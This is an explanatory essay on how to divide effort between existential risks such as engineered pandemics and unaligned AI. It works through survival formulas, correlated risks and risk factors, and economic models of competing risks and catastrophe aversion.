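# Dividing effort between existential risks when some are easier to avert than others

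## What does it mean for work on a risk to be worth less?

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. People who work to reduce these risks must divide limited money and time among them. Suppose a donor can give one grant, either to protect against engineered pandemics or to fund research on AI alignment, which means making advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend. A friend tells her that the pandemic grant is wasted if AI kills everyone anyway.

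The friend is right that if AI kills everyone, protection against pandemics will have given people some extra years at most. But the donor has to choose before she knows whether that will happen. The usual method is to calculate a grant's expected value, by multiplying the good it would do in each possible future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years is about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics (his table appears in *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours). These are rough personal judgements, but if they are anywhere near right, the friend's remark applies in about one future in ten, and the grant may do a great deal of good in the other nine.

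simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022), in *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, reach a conclusion close to the friend's by another route. They address people who believe that most moral value lies in the future, and they advise those who want the greatest impact to consider strongly either working on AI or influencing how it develops. The biggest crux, they write, is how bad biological risks could be and how those risks compare with the ones from AI. That is an argument about which work does more good. The friend made a claim about what one danger does to the worth of work on another, and the two claims can come apart.

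### What counts as an existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is the simplest case, but Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is too narrow to be the whole definition. Humanity could survive a nuclear war in small numbers, at subsistence level, and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, or extreme climate change could permanently and massively reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Each of these outcomes might be nearly as bad as extinction.

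"Potential" also needs a careful definition. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, though there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future remains open, so strictly speaking humanity has lost no potential, yet the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore interprets loss of potential as loss of expected value, which makes an existential catastrophe an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She deliberately leaves "large" vague, but both 50 and 90 per cent would qualify.

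Many authors give survival a very large value because extinction would prevent all the lives that might otherwise have followed. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, held that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to at least 10^16 lives of normal length, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation.

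Greaves points out that extinction may not be enormously bad on some views in population ethics, especially those that focus on effects on particular people rather than on total wellbeing. It may also not be enormously bad on views that put relieving suffering far ahead of happiness. But the case for reducing existential risks does not rest entirely on the distant future. 80,000 Hours calculates that a 3 per cent chance of extinction, in a world of ten billion people, amounts to 300 million expected deaths among people alive at the time.

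A donor choosing between grants for pandemics and AI doesn't need to know exactly how much the future is worth. Both grants protect the same future, so its worth scales the value of each grant equally and doesn't affect how they compare. That worth would matter if she were also considering malaria nets.

### Two senses of "worth less"

To say that the pandemic grant is worth less because of AI may mean that it does less good than it would do if AI posed no danger. It may also mean that it does less good than the best alternative use of the money. Either can hold without the other, as two invented cases show (the units of good are arbitrary):

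- The pandemic grant would do 100 units of good if AI were harmless and does 90 given the danger from AI. The best alternative does 50.
- AI is harmless, and the pandemic grant does 100 units of good. A different pandemic project, open to the same donor, would do 300.

In the first case, the danger from AI makes the grant worth less, but the donor should still make it. In the second, the grant is worth no less than before, but she should give her money to the other project.

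Ord's 1 in 10 estimate would produce the fall from 100 to 90 if the two risks were independent and an AI catastrophe destroyed everything the grant had protected. The formula for combined risks makes this exact. A grant that loses a tenth of its value is far from "wasted". The friend's reasoning also applies in reverse, since alignment research is wasted if a pandemic kills everyone first. If the mere possibility of another catastrophe were enough to rule out a grant, the donor could fund neither kind of work.

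Which sense matters depends on the decision. A government deciding whether a pandemic shield is worth its cost needs to know how much good the shield would do, so a danger that reduces that good could change its decision. Our donor has already decided to give the money away, so the second sense determines her choice. The first matters to her only if it changes the ranking of her options.

The fact that AI makes pandemic work worth less is not enough reason to fund AI work instead. The AI grant must also do more good than the pandemic grant still does after the reduction, and the size of the danger from AI does not show that it would. *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice*, a short essay, separates relative risk from relative tractability and uses nuclear war to show the difference. Its author thinks a nuclear war is unlikely before the arrival of artificial general intelligence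 (AI with roughly human abilities across the board). Even so, the essay allows that someone very well suited to nuclear issues might reduce existential risk more by working on those than by working directly on AI.

### How much good the next grant does

The donor therefore needs to know the marginal value of each option, which is the good done by the next unit of effort, given all that people are already doing. This can be small even where the work as a whole has been enormously valuable. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. Expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large organisations such as Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 a life. Vaccination is no less important than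 it was, but the best opportunities are no longer available to an individual donor.

Marginal value is hard to estimate directly. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore splits it into three factors, which multiply together:

*good done per extra unit of resources = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources)*

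When the three factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the intended quantity. The first factor is **scale**, or how much the world would gain from solving the problem completely. The second is what 80,000 Hours calls **solvability**, which it measures as the share of the problem that doubling current effort would solve. The third is **neglectedness**, or how little people already spend on the problem. A given grant increases a smaller budget by a larger proportion.

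From here on, **tractability** means the share of a risk that an extra unit of work removes. It is the product of the second and third factors in the formula. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing engineered pandemics, and doubling that would cut the risk by a tenth. (Both figures are invented.) A grant of $10 million raises spending by 1 per cent. If every dollar of the doubling reduces the risk equally, the grant removes a thousandth of the risk, and a thousandth of Ord's 1 in 30 is 1 in 30,000. Now suppose current spending is only $100 million, with all else the same. The grant then raises spending by 10 per cent and removes a hundredth of the risk, ten times as much.

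The even spread is a simplification. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so the early part of a doubling should do more than the later part. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, with each doubling of resources achieving about as much as the one before. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only if others have neglected a problem for bad reasons, since they may have stayed away because nothing works.

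Comparisons between problems also depend on how broadly each one is defined. A narrow problem such as malaria will usually look more pressing than a broad one such as global health, because the narrow definition keeps the promising part and leaves out the rest. So a donor who compares one carefully selected pandemic measure with "AI safety" in general biases the comparison in favor of the pandemic measure.

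The three factors describe one problem at a time, so it can be easy to overlook a second danger. Its effect belongs mainly in scale. Removing the pandemic risk gains less if there is a substantial **background risk**, the danger from everything other than the risk in question, because some of the futures saved from pandemics would still end in another way. 80,000 Hours says that scale should ideally also include the benefits that progress on one problem has for others. A donor who looks up a separate score for each cause will miss both effects unless the scorers have already allowed for them.

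### Two senses of "tractable"

People also use "tractable" in two ways, and this confusion does more harm because the two meanings support opposite decisions. Someone who calls pandemics more tractable than AI may be predicting that humanity will probably avert the pandemic danger whatever the donor does, which, if true, is usually a reason to spend elsewhere. Or they may mean that extra work would reduce the danger a lot, which is a reason to spend on pandemics.

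If space agencies were committed to finding and deflecting every dangerous asteroid, and were certain to succeed, the asteroid risk would be tractable only in the forecasting sense, because a further grant would have no risk left to reduce. Suppose instead that a disease had an even chance of ending civilisation, and that a vaccine programme which still lacked a funder would halve that chance. Humanity would be in grave danger, but extra money would do a great deal of good.

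However, an optimistic forecast does not always make extra work useless. *Success without dignity*, an essay on AI takeover, argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding it even if the research fields and communities devoted to that danger hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. The essay says this is no reason to relax, because the outcome could still go many different ways, and marginal effort is most valuable when that is true.

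*Different senses of alignment by default* argues that aggressive regulation is unnecessary and may do harm if market forces produce aligned AI on their own, but that modest measures will fail if alignment takes a heroic effort. The essay uses the term "affectable worlds" for the scenarios in which our choices have the greatest impact. Extra work can achieve little when success is assured or out of reach. Between these extremes, the probability of a catastrophe does not show how much a grant would change it. A 5 per cent risk with a cheap remedy may be far easier to reduce than a 50 per cent risk with none, so the donor has to ask what the money would pay for.

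### Solved alignment and a simplifying assumption

In a more careful version of the friend's remark, the donor should judge pandemic work by what it achieves in **solved-alignment worlds**, since AI ruins the others regardless. A solved-alignment world is a possible future in which developers build advanced AI and it does not escape or defeat human intentions. A future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI is not a solved-alignment world, although humanity may do well in it. Solved alignment also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a group of people could still use an obedient AI system to take control of the world.

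The arithmetic is easiest if an existential catastrophe leaves nothing of value and all futures without one are equally good. A grant can then do good only by raising the probability that no such catastrophe happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines a similar assumption called "Dichotomy". Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one of little or no value and one of very high value, with almost nothing in between, and no action can move a future outside them.

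The paper rejects Dichotomy, and it separates the two ways in which an action can matter. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe without the action and P₁ the probability with it. Let K₀ and K₁ be the expected value of the future in each case, provided that catastrophe does not occur. The action's total effect is then

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better.

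The paper's example is a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also bring more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If that future would otherwise be worth 100, and there are no other risks, removing the risk adds 1 to its expected value and the lower quality subtracts 5. On balance the world is worse off by 4, although existential risk has fallen.

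The simplifying assumption leaves out that second term. It is good enough for a first calculation of how several risks combine, and it is relaxed later, when differences between the surviving futures begin to matter. It also makes the friend's remark look stronger than it is. If an AI catastrophe left a world that still had some value, protecting that world from a pandemic would do some good.

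## Does a second danger lower the value of removing the first?

A simple model shows how far the friend's remark is right. Suppose humanity faces only two dangers, a pandemic and an AI catastrophe. Each happens once or not at all (risks that recur every century need a different calculation), and neither affects the chance of the other. If the pandemic has probability p₁ and the AI catastrophe has probability p₂, humanity survives with probability

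S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂),

because it has to escape both. Each probability assumes that humanity is still there to be destroyed, so p₂ is the chance that AI would end humanity if nothing else had done so already. Like *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the concept of that name, the formula counts every catastrophe as equally bad.

Now suppose a grant reduces the pandemic risk by one percentage point. The first bracket grows by 0.01 and the second doesn't change, so S rises by 0.01 × (1 − p₂), or 1 − p₂ percentage points. The gain is less than a full point because humanity must still survive the risk from AI even if the grant prevents the pandemic.

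If the pandemic risk is 10 per cent and the AI risk is 50 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. Cutting the pandemic risk to 9 per cent raises that chance to 45.5 per cent, a gain of 0.5 percentage points. Cutting the AI risk to 49 per cent instead raises it to 45.9 per cent, a gain of 0.9 points. If the AI risk were only 5 per cent, cutting the pandemic risk to 9 per cent would raise the chance of survival by 0.95 points.

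If the two risks are independent, then, the AI risk reduces the pandemic grant's value by the same percentage, so a 50 per cent risk halves it and a 5 per cent risk cuts it by a twentieth. The grant loses all its value only if an AI catastrophe is certain. Its value rises as other people become more likely to avert that catastrophe. Two problems have this **complementarity** when success on one raises the value of work on the other. Someone who is optimistic about alignment therefore has more reason to work on pandemics than a pessimist has.

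Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.9 points whether that risk is 20, 50 or 90 per cent, because the gain depends only on the pandemic risk. A larger AI risk does, however, reduce the value of the competing grant. When the AI risk is 90 per cent, cutting the pandemic risk by one point raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 points. In this model, then, a greater AI risk favours AI work only because it makes pandemic work less valuable.

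*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, a short essay, applies this to someone choosing a career. The risks are 90 per cent from AI, 10 per cent from biology and 1 per cent from asteroids. The person would cut the biological and asteroid risks by equal amounts and is less good at reducing the risk from AI. The AI career still raises the total chance of survival more than the asteroid career does, though the person would rule it out if they looked at each danger in isolation. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point adds about 0.89 points to the chance of survival, against 0.099 for biology and 0.09 for asteroids. A career in biology would have to remove more than nine times as many points of risk as a career in AI to be the better choice.

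### Why the gains do not add up

The arithmetic becomes stranger when someone removes a large risk completely. Let the pandemic risk be 10 per cent and the AI risk 90 per cent, still independent, and picture a hundred equally likely futures:

| What would happen if nobody prevented it | Futures out of 100 | What would save them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pandemic | 1 | Removing the pandemic risk |
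| Only the AI catastrophe | 81 | Removing the AI risk |
| Both | 9 | Removing both risks |
| Neither | 9 | Nothing needed |

The total risk is 91 per cent. Removing the pandemic risk alone raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point, and removing the AI risk alone raises it by 81. Removing both raises it by 91, which is 9 more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra 9 points are the chance that both catastrophes would strike, in which case removing only one risk saves nobody.

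This makes it impossible to give each project a fixed share of the credit. If people remove the pandemic risk first, that work adds 1 point and the AI work that follows adds 90. If they remove the AI risk first, the AI work adds 81 points and the pandemic work adds 10, ten times as much as when it came first. Neither order is the correct one for dividing the credit, but a donor needs to know only the marginal value of her own grant.

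She should therefore use the AI risk she expects to remain after other people's work. If she is sure that they will remove it, eliminating the pandemic risk is worth 10 points to her, even though it would be worth only 1 today. But a forecast of 90 per cent may already allow for the chance that alignment researchers succeed. In that case she should use the forecast unadjusted, since raising the value of pandemic work again would count their success twice. A single funder who could remove both risks should compare the cost of removing both with the 91 points gained.

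Comparing probabilities alone can also mislead. *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay on Toby Ord's 2020 book about existential risk, compares an AI risk of 1 in 6 with an asteroid risk of 1 in 100,000. It concludes from their ratio that eliminating the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable as eliminating the asteroid risk. The survival formula gives about 20,000, so the claim holds and the ratio of probabilities is fairly close. With risks of 90 and 10 per cent, however, the probabilities differ by a factor of 9, while the gains from eliminating each risk differ by a factor of 81.

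### How much it matters in practice

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) derived the best way to divide a budget between independent risks, where the chances of surviving each one multiply. They assumed that every dollar spent on a given danger adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Their method divides the current chance of surviving each danger by the number of points that the whole budget would add to that chance. Money goes first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it reaches the ratio of the next danger, the two share what is left.

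In one example, humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Its chance of surviving both is the product of the two, 1.6 per cent. Raising the 4 to 9 increases this to 3.6 per cent, while raising the 40 to 80 increases it to 3.2 per cent. The smaller increase does more good, although it adds only an eighth as many percentage points, because it multiplies one chance by 2.25 while the larger increase only doubles the other.

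Complementarity gives a funder with a modest budget only a small reason to split it between risks. In the earlier example, with a pandemic risk of 10 per cent and an AI risk of 50 per cent, the whole budget might take either 9 percentage points off the pandemic risk or 5 off the AI risk. The ratios are then equal (0.9 ÷ 0.09 and 0.5 ÷ 0.05 are both 10), so under the rule the funder should split the budget evenly. The chance of survival would then be 49.6 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent if the whole budget went to either risk.

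People do not find this intuitive. Elga and colleagues asked 783 people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three disasters. Participants saw how probable each disaster was and how far the full budget would reduce that probability. Their aim was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. On average they spread the money more evenly than they should have. They favoured the dangers that money would reduce most, but gave too little to the ones that humanity was least likely to survive.

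The researchers then tried two other wordings on new participants. One described chances of survival instead of chances of disaster. The other also stated the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, which the calculation requires. Neither improved the answers, and 59 per cent of the people who saw the factor failed a trial included as a check. The researchers therefore recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. The participants were members of the public, so policymakers might do better. The researchers also concede that constant returns are unrealistic.

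The problems in the experiment covered a very wide range of risks, and real risks may be much lower. When Elga summarised the paper online, a commenter argued that multiplying the chances of survival hardly matters in practice, because he thought the chance of surviving near-term extinction threats was close to 100 per cent. If no risk is above about 10 per cent, the reductions roughly add up, and a funder can look for whatever removes the most percentage points of risk per dollar.

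Elga largely agreed. He gave the example of two dangers, one that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and another that it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. A small cut in the greater danger improves the overall chance of survival by 10 per cent more than an equal cut in the lesser one does. If the chance of surviving the greater danger were 80 per cent, the advantage would be about 24 per cent. He added that Ord makes a similar point in "Surprises when combining risks", an appendix to *The Precipice*, which is that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

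On Ord's own estimates, the effect is modest. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, give his figure for the total existential risk this century as 1 in 6. He puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If the risks are independent, pandemic work faces a background risk of about 14 per cent and AI work one of about 7 per cent. After discounting for these background risks, removing a percentage point of AI risk is worth about 7 per cent more than removing a percentage point of pandemic risk. Nobody can predict a grant's effect accurately enough for that difference to decide where the money should go. For someone who puts the AI risk at 50 or 90 per cent, the same calculation gives AI work a large advantage per point.

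### A third danger that nobody can avert

Now add a third independent danger, which has a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity and which no grant can reduce. An undetectable asteroid will do. Survival becomes

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × 0.8.

With the pandemic risk at 10 per cent and the AI risk at 50, cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point now raises the chance of survival by 0.4 points instead of 0.5, and cutting the AI risk by one point raises it by 0.72 instead of 0.9. Both reductions lose a fifth of their value, but the AI reduction is still worth 1.8 times as much, so the donor can ignore the asteroid when choosing between them. The same is true of any number of further dangers, provided they are independent of the first two and neither grant affects them. Pessimism about unknown threats is therefore no reason to prefer either kind of work over the other.

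The asteroid does matter if she is also considering something whose benefits don't depend on humanity's long-term survival. Malaria nets protect children over the next few years, and most of that benefit arrives even if an asteroid hits decades later. Suppose that without the asteroid she would value the pandemic grant at 100 units and the nets at 90. The asteroid reduces the grant's value to 80 and barely changes the value of the nets, so she should now buy nets. It also lowers the AI grant's value relative to nets by the same proportion.

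### When the dangers are connected

The assumption so far, that the two catastrophes are independent, is convenient but probably false. A commenter on the career essay objected that many uncertainties affect several dangers at once, such as the chance that civilisation would recover after a collapse. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the wider habit of treating risks as almost independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which single risk is the biggest.

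Let q be the probability that both catastrophes would strike if nobody prevented them. Removing the pandemic risk saves only the futures in which the pandemic alone would strike, so it gains p₁ − q. Removing the AI risk gains p₂ − q. Even if the donor knows that p₁ is 10 per cent and p₂ is 50 per cent, q could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent:

| Relation between the catastrophes | q | Total risk | Gain from removing the pandemic risk | Gain from removing the AI risk |
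|---|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0% | 60% | 10 points | 50 points |
| They are independent | 5% | 55% | 5 points | 45 points |
| The pandemic strikes only in worlds that AI would destroy anyway | 10% | 50% | 0 points | 40 points |

The overall AI risk is 50 per cent in every row, but the strength of the friend's objection varies. It is fully correct if the pandemic strikes only in worlds that AI would destroy anyway, because pandemic work alone then cannot save anyone in the long run, and it has no force if the two catastrophes exclude each other. The discount depends on the chance of an AI catastrophe in the futures where a pandemic would otherwise have ended humanity, which can be far above or below the overall AI risk.

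In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord gets his 10 per cent estimate of the risk from AI by combining a chance of about 50 per cent that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 per cent chance that, if they do, humanity fails to keep control of its future. Engineered pandemics may well be more likely in futures where technology advances quickly, which are also the futures most likely to contain such AI. If every future that a pandemic grant saved contained such AI, the risk from AI would lower the grant's value by a fifth instead of a tenth.

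*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes Ord as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". If he is right, assuming independence usually understates how much one danger lowers the value of work on another. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, discusses an exception involving unfriendly AI and the "great filter", a supposed obstacle that prevents nearly all life from spreading through space and would explain why we see no alien civilisations. An AI that destroyed its makers could spread through space itself, so it would not explain the absence. Miller treats the two dangers as anti-correlated and builds models in which at most one of them threatens humanity. Strong evidence for both may then be a reason for more optimism, since evidence for each danger counts against the other.

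Since nobody can measure these correlations well, Ord proposes first assuming that the risks are independent, then trying full correlation and full anti-correlation to see how the answer changes. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks whether this check is useful. In the example above, removing the AI risk gains 40 points more than removing the pandemic risk in every row, so the correlation would not affect the choice for someone who could remove either risk for the same price.

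When one risk costs more to remove than the other, the better project can depend on how the risks are correlated. Suppose removing the pandemic risk costs $1 billion and removing the AI risk costs $6 billion (invented figures). If the catastrophes exclude each other, a billion dollars buys 10 percentage points through pandemic work and about 8 through AI work. If they are independent, it buys 5 and 7.5, so AI work becomes the better project even though the probabilities and prices are the same. A funder in this position needs at least a rough estimate of the correlation.

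### Working on a shared cause

Risks can be correlated because a single condition makes several catastrophes more likely at once. Ord calls such a condition a risk factor, and his main example is war between great powers. Such a war might not end humanity directly, but it could weaken the cooperation that controls dangerous technology or give governments reasons to use that technology.

An invented example shows what work on a shared cause can achieve. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a great-power war. The pandemic risk is 30 per cent with a war and 5 per cent without one, and the AI risk is 70 per cent with a war and 45 per cent without one. On average, these are the familiar 10 and 50 per cent. Suppose also that the war is the only link between the two risks. Humanity's chance of survival is then 21 per cent with a war, about 52 per cent without one, and 46 per cent overall.

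A pandemic programme that cut the wartime pandemic risk to its peacetime level would raise the chance of survival by 1.5 percentage points. An AI programme that did the same for the AI risk would raise it by 3.5 points. Preventing the war would raise it by 6.25 points, more than the two programmes' separate gains combined. The pandemic programme adds little because AI destroys 70 per cent of the wartime futures it saves from the pandemic. Preventing the war also lowers the AI risk, so it saves some futures that need both improvements. The AI risk would only fall to 45 per cent, however, so AI would still destroy nearly half of the futures saved from the pandemic.

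A commenter in the discussion started by Eevee (2022), *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, quotes Ord's estimate of the risk from war between great powers. Ord guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other in that time. With a total risk of 1 in 6, that comes to 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. He thinks this makes great-power war a larger contributor than most of the specific risks he examines, and he considers it safe to say that it contributes more than all natural risks combined.

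That figure is already part of the 1 in 6, because the war does its damage largely through dangers that have their own estimates. Anyone who adds Ord's figure for war to his figures for AI and pandemics will count some catastrophes twice. People can also define risk factors too freely. The same commenter points out that the public's failure to give existential risks enough priority could count as a factor as large as all the risks combined. The size of a factor's contribution is therefore a poor guide to what a grant could change. Ord's calculation is for a world in which the great powers are certain to stay at peace, but a donor can at most make war slightly less likely.

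Eevee doubts that the line between risks and risk factors is very sharp. An engineered pandemic might kill everyone directly, or it might cause a famine or a war that does. On this view, priorities should depend on the overall probability of catastrophe given some combination of factors. This view is compatible with Ord's approach, but it makes pandemic work look more valuable than the two-risk model does, because preventing a pandemic may also prevent some of the catastrophes counted as other risks.

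Some catastrophes need several events to coincide. The reference entry *compound existential risk* takes an analogy from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, who describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted traffic to the airport. The airport normally kept taxiing planes apart from those taking off, but it was too congested to do so that day. Similarly, climate change might have a small chance of ending humanity by itself and a further chance of doing so in combination with something else.

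For dangers of this kind, complementarity is reversed, so removing one makes removing the other less valuable. Suppose humanity would survive either a war or a global crop failure but not both, and the chance of both is 10 per cent. Preventing either one removes the whole 10 per cent risk. Preventing the other as well then adds nothing to humanity's chance of survival, though it might save many lives. A donor who expects diplomats to keep the peace therefore has less reason to pay for emergency food.

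## What do economists find when people or societies face several dangers at once?

In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue that evaluators may seriously understate how much good a programme against a single disease does, because they usually count only its effect on that disease. Some people regard such programmes as a waste, since a child whom a vaccine saves from measles may soon die of malaria instead. Economists who later modelled whole societies found what looks like the opposite result, that averting one catastrophe makes it less worthwhile to avert another.

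### People who can die of several causes

Dow and his co-authors begin from the fact that nobody can die twice. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks*, restates their model. Let T₁ be the age at which one cause would kill a person if there were no others, T₂ the age at which another would, and so on. The person's actual length of life is the smallest of these numbers:

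T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Suppose heart disease would kill a man at 60 and cancer would kill him at 70. If he pays to delay only the cancer until 80, he gains nothing. If he delays the heart disease until 70, he gains ten years, but any further delay is useless unless he delays the cancer too. He therefore does best to spend his money so that the two ages are equal. Now suppose a free public programme delays his heart disease until 80. Delaying the cancer can now give him up to ten more years, so he has a reason to pay for it. The heart disease programme therefore reduces deaths from cancer too.

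Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, looked for this effect in data from the United Nations' Expanded Programme on Immunization. They reported evidence of spillovers between medically unrelated causes of death that affect each other only through people's behaviour. A closely related paper, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, uses the programme's vaccinations against tetanus in newborns. A tetanus vaccine doesn't prevent malaria, for example, but parents who no longer expect to lose their baby to tetanus have more reason to buy a bed net. Such evidence is hard to interpret because families who accept vaccines may also take better care of their children in other ways.

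Chang accepts the reasoning about equal ages for people who know when each cause would kill them, but not for people who don't know. Suppose that, at every age, one disease kills 1 per cent of people a year and another kills 3 per cent. People would live for 100 years on average with only the milder disease, and for about 33 years with only the deadlier one. With both, the average is 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.03), or 25 years. Halving the rate of the milder disease raises this to 28.6 years. Spending on the lesser danger therefore does some good even while the greater one remains, because people don't know which will kill them first.

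Success against one disease still raises the value of work on the other, so the complementarity in the survival formula also appears when benefits are measured in years of life. If doctors first cut the rate of the deadlier disease from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, average life rises to 50 years. Halving the rate of the milder disease then adds about 17 years, compared with 3.6 without the first cut.

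People won't necessarily spend more on the milder disease, because someone who expects to live longer has to spread the same wealth over more years, which leaves less for medicine. Chang finds that the spillover is certain if the complementarity between treatments outweighs all such opposing effects combined. Otherwise, some kinds of prevention may become substitutes, so that cheaper care for one disease leads people to spend less on another.

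### What a person will pay for safety

Economists often measure the value of safety by what people would pay for it. If ten thousand people would each pay $500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that a background risk of death lowers this value, under reasonable assumptions about people's attitudes to risk and to what they leave their heirs. The reduction can be substantial if the background risk is large but is negligible if it is small.

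A simple calculation shows why heirs matter. Suppose a woman has a probability q of dying from something she can't control, and she can pay to reduce a separate, very small risk. Let G be how much better she considers living than dying. An extra dollar is worth *a* to her if she lives and *b* if she dies and her heirs receive it. The most she will pay per unit of risk is then

(1 − q) × G ÷ [(1 − q) × *a* + q × *b*].

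The numerator contains the discount from the survival formula, (1 − q), because protection helps her only if she survives the other danger. The denominator is the value of the money she gives up. If she doesn't care about her heirs, *b* is zero and (1 − q) cancels. The background risk reduces the value of protection and of her money by the same proportion, since she may not live to spend it, so she will pay exactly as much as before.

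Now suppose she values a dollar left to her heirs half as much as a dollar she lives to spend. A background risk of 50 per cent then cuts what she will pay by a third, and one of 1 per cent cuts it by about half a per cent. Like the malaria nets in the donor's choice, her bequest keeps its value even if the background danger strikes.

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt conclude that economists who ignore background risk are unlikely to make large errors in most applications. This is reassuring when the background risks are everyday risks of death, which are mostly small, but not when someone thinks AI has a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity.

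### Two catastrophes that shrink the economy

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) ask which catastrophes a society should avert when preventing each one takes a large share of its income. The catastrophes they consider reduce consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy, but humanity survives.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes, say a pandemic and a war, are certain to strike on a future date unless society prevents them. Each halves consumption, so a starting consumption of 1 falls to 1/2 if one strikes and to 1/4 if both do. To avert either, society must give up a fixed share of its consumption, both now and on that future date.

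The answer depends on how much more harm a loss of consumption does when there is less to begin with. Economists describe this with a number called relative risk aversion, written η (eta). Martin and Pindyck define the utility of consuming C as C^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η), which is −1/C when η is 2. Utility then falls by one unit when consumption drops from 1 to 1/2, and by two units when it drops from 1/2 to 1/4, even though the second drop in consumption is half as large.

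Welfare is the sum of utility now and utility later. If both catastrophes strike, welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. If society averts the war at no cost, welfare is −1 − 2 = −3. Giving up a share w of consumption in both periods changes −3 to −3 ÷ (1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40 per cent. This 40 per cent is society's **willingness to pay** to avert the war while still facing the pandemic, which is the largest sacrifice that would leave it no worse off.

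If there were no danger of a pandemic, the war alone would reduce welfare to −3, and averting it would give −2 ÷ (1 − w). Society would then pay only 33 per cent to avert the war, rather than 40. Because the pandemic will make people poorer, the consumption that the war would destroy matters more to them. Society would pay 60 per cent to avert both catastrophes, not the 80 per cent obtained by adding 40 and 40.

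Suppose each catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption to avert. Society would pay 40 per cent to avert either one, so both projects are worth doing when judged separately. But welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert exactly one. Once it has averted the war, only the pandemic remains, and averting that is worth just 33 per cent of what society has left, which is less than the 35 per cent it would cost.

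The value of η decides whether a looming pandemic makes people willing to pay more or less to avert the war. Repeating the calculation for other values gives:

| Relative risk aversion (η) | Willingness to pay if the war is the only danger | Willingness to pay if the pandemic also looms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 3 | 37% | 46% |

The pandemic leaves less for the war to destroy, which lowers the value of averting the war, but it also makes each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. These two effects cancel when η is 1, because every halving of consumption then does equal harm. When η is above 1, the second effect is larger, so the pandemic makes averting the war more valuable overall. Martin and Pindyck note that economists who study financial markets and the wider economy usually put η between 2 and 5, or higher.

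### Benefits add, costs multiply

In their full model, consumption grows steadily and several types of catastrophe occur at random. Each catastrophe permanently reduces consumption by an uncertain proportion, and any type can happen more than once. Society can eliminate a type of catastrophe by giving up a fixed share of consumption forever.

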